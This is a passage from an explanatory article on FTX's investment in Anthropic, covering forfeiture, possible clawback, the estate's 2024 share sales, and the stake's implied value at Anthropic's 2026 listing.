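Federal prosecutors can also take property that a convicted person gained through crime, but they do not appear to have claimed the Anthropic shares. In January 2023 they listed ten accounts, with assets worth almost $700 million, that they would seek if Bankman-Fried was convicted. Fortune (2023) reported that most of the value was in about 55 million shares of Robinhood, a stock-trading company. The court's final forfeiture order of February 2025 covered roughly $1 billion in financial assets and two aircraft. The Anthropic shares are not among the assets described in CoinDesk's *Private Jets, Political Cash Among $1B in Sam Bankman-Fried's Forfeited Assets* (2025), and the estate had sold its stake by then.

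Part of the reason may be that the Robinhood stock belonged to Emergent Fidelity Technologies, a company that Bankman-Fried and Wang owned personally, whereas the Anthropic stock belonged to one of the bankrupt companies. This can't be the whole explanation, since the government also took cryptocurrency held for Alameda at the exchange Binance.

The much larger figure of $11.02 billion in news reports is the amount the court ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit. It is a personal money judgment based on what he gained from the fraud, not the value of property the government had found. The customers' argument about ownership came up again over the assets the government did seize. The estate claimed several of them, while lawyers for a group of creditors said a large part belonged to customers, according to International Business Times' *3 Groups File Competing Claims For Sam Bankman-Fried's $11B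 Forfeited Assets*.

### Whether Anthropic had to return the money

In November 2022, soon after FTX failed, users on the EA Forum asked whether Anthropic might have to return the money, and whether it had received all of it yet. One suggested that the FTX estate might try to undo the share purchase by arguing that FTX was insolvent at the time and had overpaid for ideological reasons.

A bankruptcy estate can seek to recover payments the company made in the two years before the bankruptcy if it made them to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return. Both possible dates for the Anthropic payment, October 2021 and April 2022, fall within that period. But someone who received the money in good faith can keep it to the extent that they gave value in exchange. If a thief spends a stolen $100 on a fairly priced painting, the gallery can keep the money if it had no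 reason to suspect him, and the victim can go after the painting.

Anthropic was in much the same position as the gallery, since it had given FTX shares in exchange for the money. The best argument that the shares were worth less than FTX paid is that the price had risen steeply since the Series A, even though the stock reportedly carried no votes. But investors outside FTX joined the same round, and Google later seems to have paid the same price. There is no public evidence that Anthropic knew where the money came from. Ellison and Singh, the two FTX insiders in the round, have admitted their part in the fraud, but they didn't work at Anthropic, so what they knew doesn't count as its knowledge.

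The estate is not known to have made any claim against Anthropic. It kept the shares and said it would work with the company to sell them. Suing would have made sense only if the shares were worth less than the $500 million FTX had paid, since the estate could not expect to keep them and get the money back too. In November 2022 it seemed quite possible that they were worth less, and one EA Forum writer thought it would be very hard to sell them for anything close to that price.

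None of this settles whether Anthropic had a moral duty to offer the money back once it learned that it had probably come from FTX's customers. Returning it would have meant giving up most of what Anthropic had raised. FTX's creditors would also have received less, because the estate later sold the shares at a profit, though nobody could have known that then.

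## The 2024 sale of the FTX stake and the dispute over its timing

The FTX estate sold its 44.5 million Anthropic shares in the spring of 2024 for $1.34 billion, about 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried's companies had paid. If it had kept them until Anthropic listed in November 2026, they would have been worth roughly $43 billion. Bankman-Fried blames the estate's managers for selling too soon. The managers defend the sale on the basis of what anyone could have known in 2024. Under the bankruptcy rules, most of the extra money from a later sale would not have gone to FTX's customers.

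### How the estate sold the shares

John J. Ray III, who took over as chief executive when FTX failed, first tried to sell the stake in 2023. According to FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale*, that attempt broke down in June because due diligence, the checks buyers make before they commit, dragged on. The delay was lucky because Anthropic's share price had not yet risen above what FTX had paid, and a sale that summer would probably have brought in about $500 million and no profit.

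In February 2024, the estate tried again to sell its stake, asking the bankruptcy court for permission to do so by auction or privately. Dilution had by then cut the stake to 7.84% of Anthropic. The estate's lawyers blacked out the price they wanted, arguing that publishing it could deter higher offers, according to The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*.

Outsiders had to guess what the stake was worth. At the $18 billion valuation reported in December 2023, it was worth about $1.4 billion. At the $15 billion valuation reported by *The New York Times* and mentioned in Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*, it was worth about $1.2 billion. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) suggested "well over $2 billion", apparently by applying FTX's original percentage to the new valuation without accounting for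 dilution.

A month after Judge Dorsey approved the sale on 22 February, the estate filed agreements to sell 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment, is tied to Mubadala, an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried and Ellison had both worked, was the second largest. Unchained lists the Ford Foundation and the venture firm HOF Capital among the smaller buyers.

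The estate sold the rest of its stake two months later. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* dates the court filing to 31 May 2024 and gives the proceeds as $452.2 million. The main buyer was G Squared, a venture capital fund. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* also names Fund FG-BLU and mentions more than a dozen other hedge funds and investment companies. The two sales brought in $1.34 billion in total. Both articles give the total as $800 million, which is roughly the estate's profit.

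| Buyer | Sale | Shares | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC | March | 16.66 million | $500 million |
| Jane Street | March | 3.3 million | $100 million |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | March | 1.5 million | $44 million |
| Craig Falls of Jane Street, personally | March | about 0.7 million | $20 million |
| Other March buyers | March | about 7.4 million | about $220 million |
| G Squared | May | 4.5 million | $135 million |
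| Other May buyers | May | about 10.5 million | about $317 million |
| **Total** | | **44.5 million** | **$1.34 billion** |

*Falls's share count and the rows for other buyers are calculated from the rest.*

For Fidelity, the table uses the $44 million in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The $50 million in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* would mean that Fidelity paid $33 a share, when everyone else seems to have paid $30. Both sales work out at that price:

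$884 million ÷ 29.5 million ≈ $30

$452 million ÷ 15 million ≈ $30

All 44,539,240 shares at exactly $30 come to $1.336 billion, which matches the reported proceeds.

This was a fair price for the time. It matched what Anthropic had been charging for new stock since October 2023 and valued the company at about $17 billion, between the two valuations in the press. The estate did much worse that spring with its locked SOL, a cryptocurrency it held in a form that could not be traded until later (Fortune, *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount*, 2024).

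CNBC, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money and that its executives cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake*. Other accounts say FTX made the decision, but Anthropic is more likely. PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* says Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge potential investors, although they took no part in the fundraising. FinanceFeeds' headline wrongly says that investors from the United Arab Emirates were also excluded. Abu Dhabi's ATIC was in fact the largest buyer. Excluding the Saudis may have cost the estate some money, but the price it got was still fair.

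### What the shares would have been worth at the listing

The highest estimate is $117.6 billion, from EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The article calculates this as 7.84% of a company worth $1.5 trillion and describes it as an estimate "before later dilution". Anthropic sold a great deal of stock after January 2024, so the stake would have fallen below 7.84% unless its holder bought more shares.

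Counting shares avoids this problem. Anthropic's stock closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in Decrypt, uses that price to value the former FTX stake at $43.28 billion. But 44,539,240 shares at $97.17 come to $4.33 billion. The larger figure is right only if a stock split had turned each old share into ten by the time of the listing. A split gives every holder more shares, each worth proportionately less, and leaves everyone's percentage the same.

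Basis Desk doesn't mention a stock split, but there must have been one. Grigera Naón reports that the top of the proposed price range, $78, valued Anthropic at roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 17.9 billion shares. Anthropic had about 568 million shares in January 2024. Without a split, it would have had to issue more than 17 billion new shares in under three years, and someone who paid $30 a share in 2024 would have only tripled their money while the company's value rose eightyfold. With a ten-for-one split, the share count grew a little more than threefold, which is believable for a company that raised so much money.

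This reasoning is stronger evidence that a split happened than that the ratio was ten. Other journalists' estimates from before the listing also require a ratio of about ten, so that figure is very likely correct, though unconfirmed.

| Estimate | Basis | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | 7.84% of $1.5 trillion | $117.6 billion |
| Huxiu | Proposed price range | over $30 billion |
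| Grigera Naón | Proposed price range | over $35 billion |
| Basis Desk | Opening price, $111.50 | $49.66 billion |
| Basis Desk | Closing price, $97.17 | $43.28 billion |

After a ten-for-one split, FTX would have held about 445 million shares, or roughly 2.5% of the listed company. At EconoTimes' $1.5 trillion valuation, that stake would be worth about $37 billion, less than a third of the outlet's published estimate.

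Even $43.3 billion is a value on paper. The stake would have lost more than $6 billion between the opening and close of that first day. Large early stockholders also usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell, and trying to sell 445 million shares quickly would push the price down.

Grigera Naón's article wrongly credits Jane Street with the whole $1.34 billion purchase, and so with the whole gain. Jane Street bought about 7% of the shares the estate sold. If Jane Street and ATIC kept all their shares, Jane Street's were worth about $3.2 billion at the first day's close and ATIC's about $16 billion.

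### The arguments for selling and for waiting

Bankman-Fried told *The New York Times* in November 2026 that the sale frustrated him, and he criticized the administrators who took over FTX. Judging by the listing, the estate gave up about $42 billion to get $1.34 billion two and a half years earlier.

Other sales by the estate seem to support him. Basis Desk reports that in 2023 the estate sold a stake in Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $200,000, the same price FTX had paid. SpaceX has since reportedly acquired Anysphere at a valuation of $60 billion. The estate also sold at least 25 million locked SOL tokens at about $64 each in 2024, and SOL reached $293.31 in January 2025.

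SOL had fallen back to $68.50 on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's first day of trading. The estate's sale of SOL would have looked like a disaster in January 2025, but by late 2026 the estate seemed to have lost very little by it. Anthropic's shares could also fall, and in 2024 nobody knew whether they would rise.

According to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, the estate's motion asked for freedom to sell in portions, at "optimal and appropriate" times after Anthropic had raised capital. Unchained reports that the estate wanted to sell so it could benefit from the popularity of AI and avoid further dilution.

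Dilution was a poor reason to sell, because the shares' value rose 32-fold after the sale even though they shrank from 7.84% of Anthropic to about 2.5%. The point about AI's popularity was more sensible, since enthusiasm for a technology can fade, although in this case it grew.

The estate's best defense is that its job was to turn what was left of FTX into cash for people who had been waiting since November 2022, not to run an investment fund. It had a great deal of money in one private company with no date for a listing. Early in 2024 Andrew Dietderich, the estate's lawyer, told the court that full repayment was an "objective within reach" but not a "guarantee". Selling the shares made full repayment more certain, whereas holding them risked losses if the value of AI companies crashed.

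The buyers' behavior also supports the estate, because it suggests that almost no one foresaw how much Anthropic's value would rise. Dozens of investors, including some of the most sophisticated in the world, looked at the company in 2024 and paid $30 a share. Any of them who foresaw the rise could have offered $60 and still made 16 times their money.

Bankman-Fried was known for judging gambles by their expected value, and by that measure even a small chance of a large gain could justify holding the shares. If they would end up worth either $43.3 billion or nothing, a 3.1% chance of the higher value would have made keeping them worth as much, on average, as selling them for $1.34 billion. This reasoning is sensible for a rich investor with many such bets, but it is a bad way to look after the savings of people who have already lost access to them.

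The second sale is harder to defend than the first because the estate needed money less urgently by then. On 7 May 2024 it filed a revised repayment plan and announced that it expected to repay customers in full with interest. It then sold its last 15 million shares for $30 a share, the same price it had accepted in March. Keeping them would have put $452 million at risk, a small part of what the estate had to distribute, and they would have been worth more than $14 billion at the listing. There was still a case for selling, because the plan paid people in cash and keeping an estate open for years is expensive.

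### Who would have gained by waiting

Bankruptcy law values a creditor's claim as of the day the company files. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, in which Dorsey ruled on the value of several cryptocurrencies, applies this rule to FTX, which filed on 11 November 2022. A customer with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim for about $17,000, the price that day, even though bitcoin was trading at almost $59,000 when Anthropic listed. A rise in the price of Anthropic's shares didn't increase the claim either.

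Dorsey confirmed the repayment plan in October 2024. His order, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*, provides for customers to receive cash plus interest at 9% a year, which the plan calls the "Consensus Rate". When the estate announced the terms in May, it expected 98% of creditors by number to receive about 118% of their claims. Customers who had held dollars got back more than their 2022 balances, but those who had held bitcoin got back far less than their coins would have been worth.

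No creditor could receive more than full payment with interest while lower-ranked claimants went unpaid. Any surplus would have gone next to certain tax and other government claims, then to FTX's preferred stockholders, and finally to its common stockholders. The preferred stockholders included venture firms such as Sequoia Capital and Paradigm. Axios says such firms invested about $2 billion in FTX and wrote it off long ago.

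A surplus of tens of billions of dollars would have reached the ordinary stockholders at the bottom of that list, the largest of whom was Bankman-Fried. He probably would not have kept the money, since the government could have pursued it under the $11.02 billion forfeiture judgment against him.

Customers would have received part of a surplus indirectly, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, had a $4 billion claim and agreed that money paid on it should go to FTX's victims. The claim was less than a tenth of the stake's value at the listing.

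All this assumes the plan would have been the same if the estate had kept the shares, which is doubtful. Creditors voted on the plan, and they would have bargained harder if the estate's assets were visibly rising in value. Customers would also have had more reason to press their claim to own the shares. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, Sunil Kavuri told Judge Kaplan that customers were not "unsecured creditors" and that gains on FTX's assets should be theirs.

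The confirmed plan settled that argument. The settlement covered disputes about tracing assets and about FTX's terms of service, and it treated all the assets the estate had listed as the estate's property. If customers had won instead and the estate had kept the shares, Easton's minimum of 77% would have entitled customers to about $33 billion at the listing. Customers therefore had much more to gain from waiting if they were owners than if they were creditors.

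The objecting customers had asked to bid for the shares with what FTX owed them. This might have suited both groups, since customers who wanted certainty could have taken cash and those who believed in Anthropic could have taken the risk of holding shares. It would have been awkward to arrange because there were millions of claims and Anthropic, as a private company, could challenge its new stockholders, though a trust could perhaps have held the shares for the customers. A customer who exchanged $10,000 of their claim for shares at $30 would have had about $324,000 at the close on 19 November 2026.
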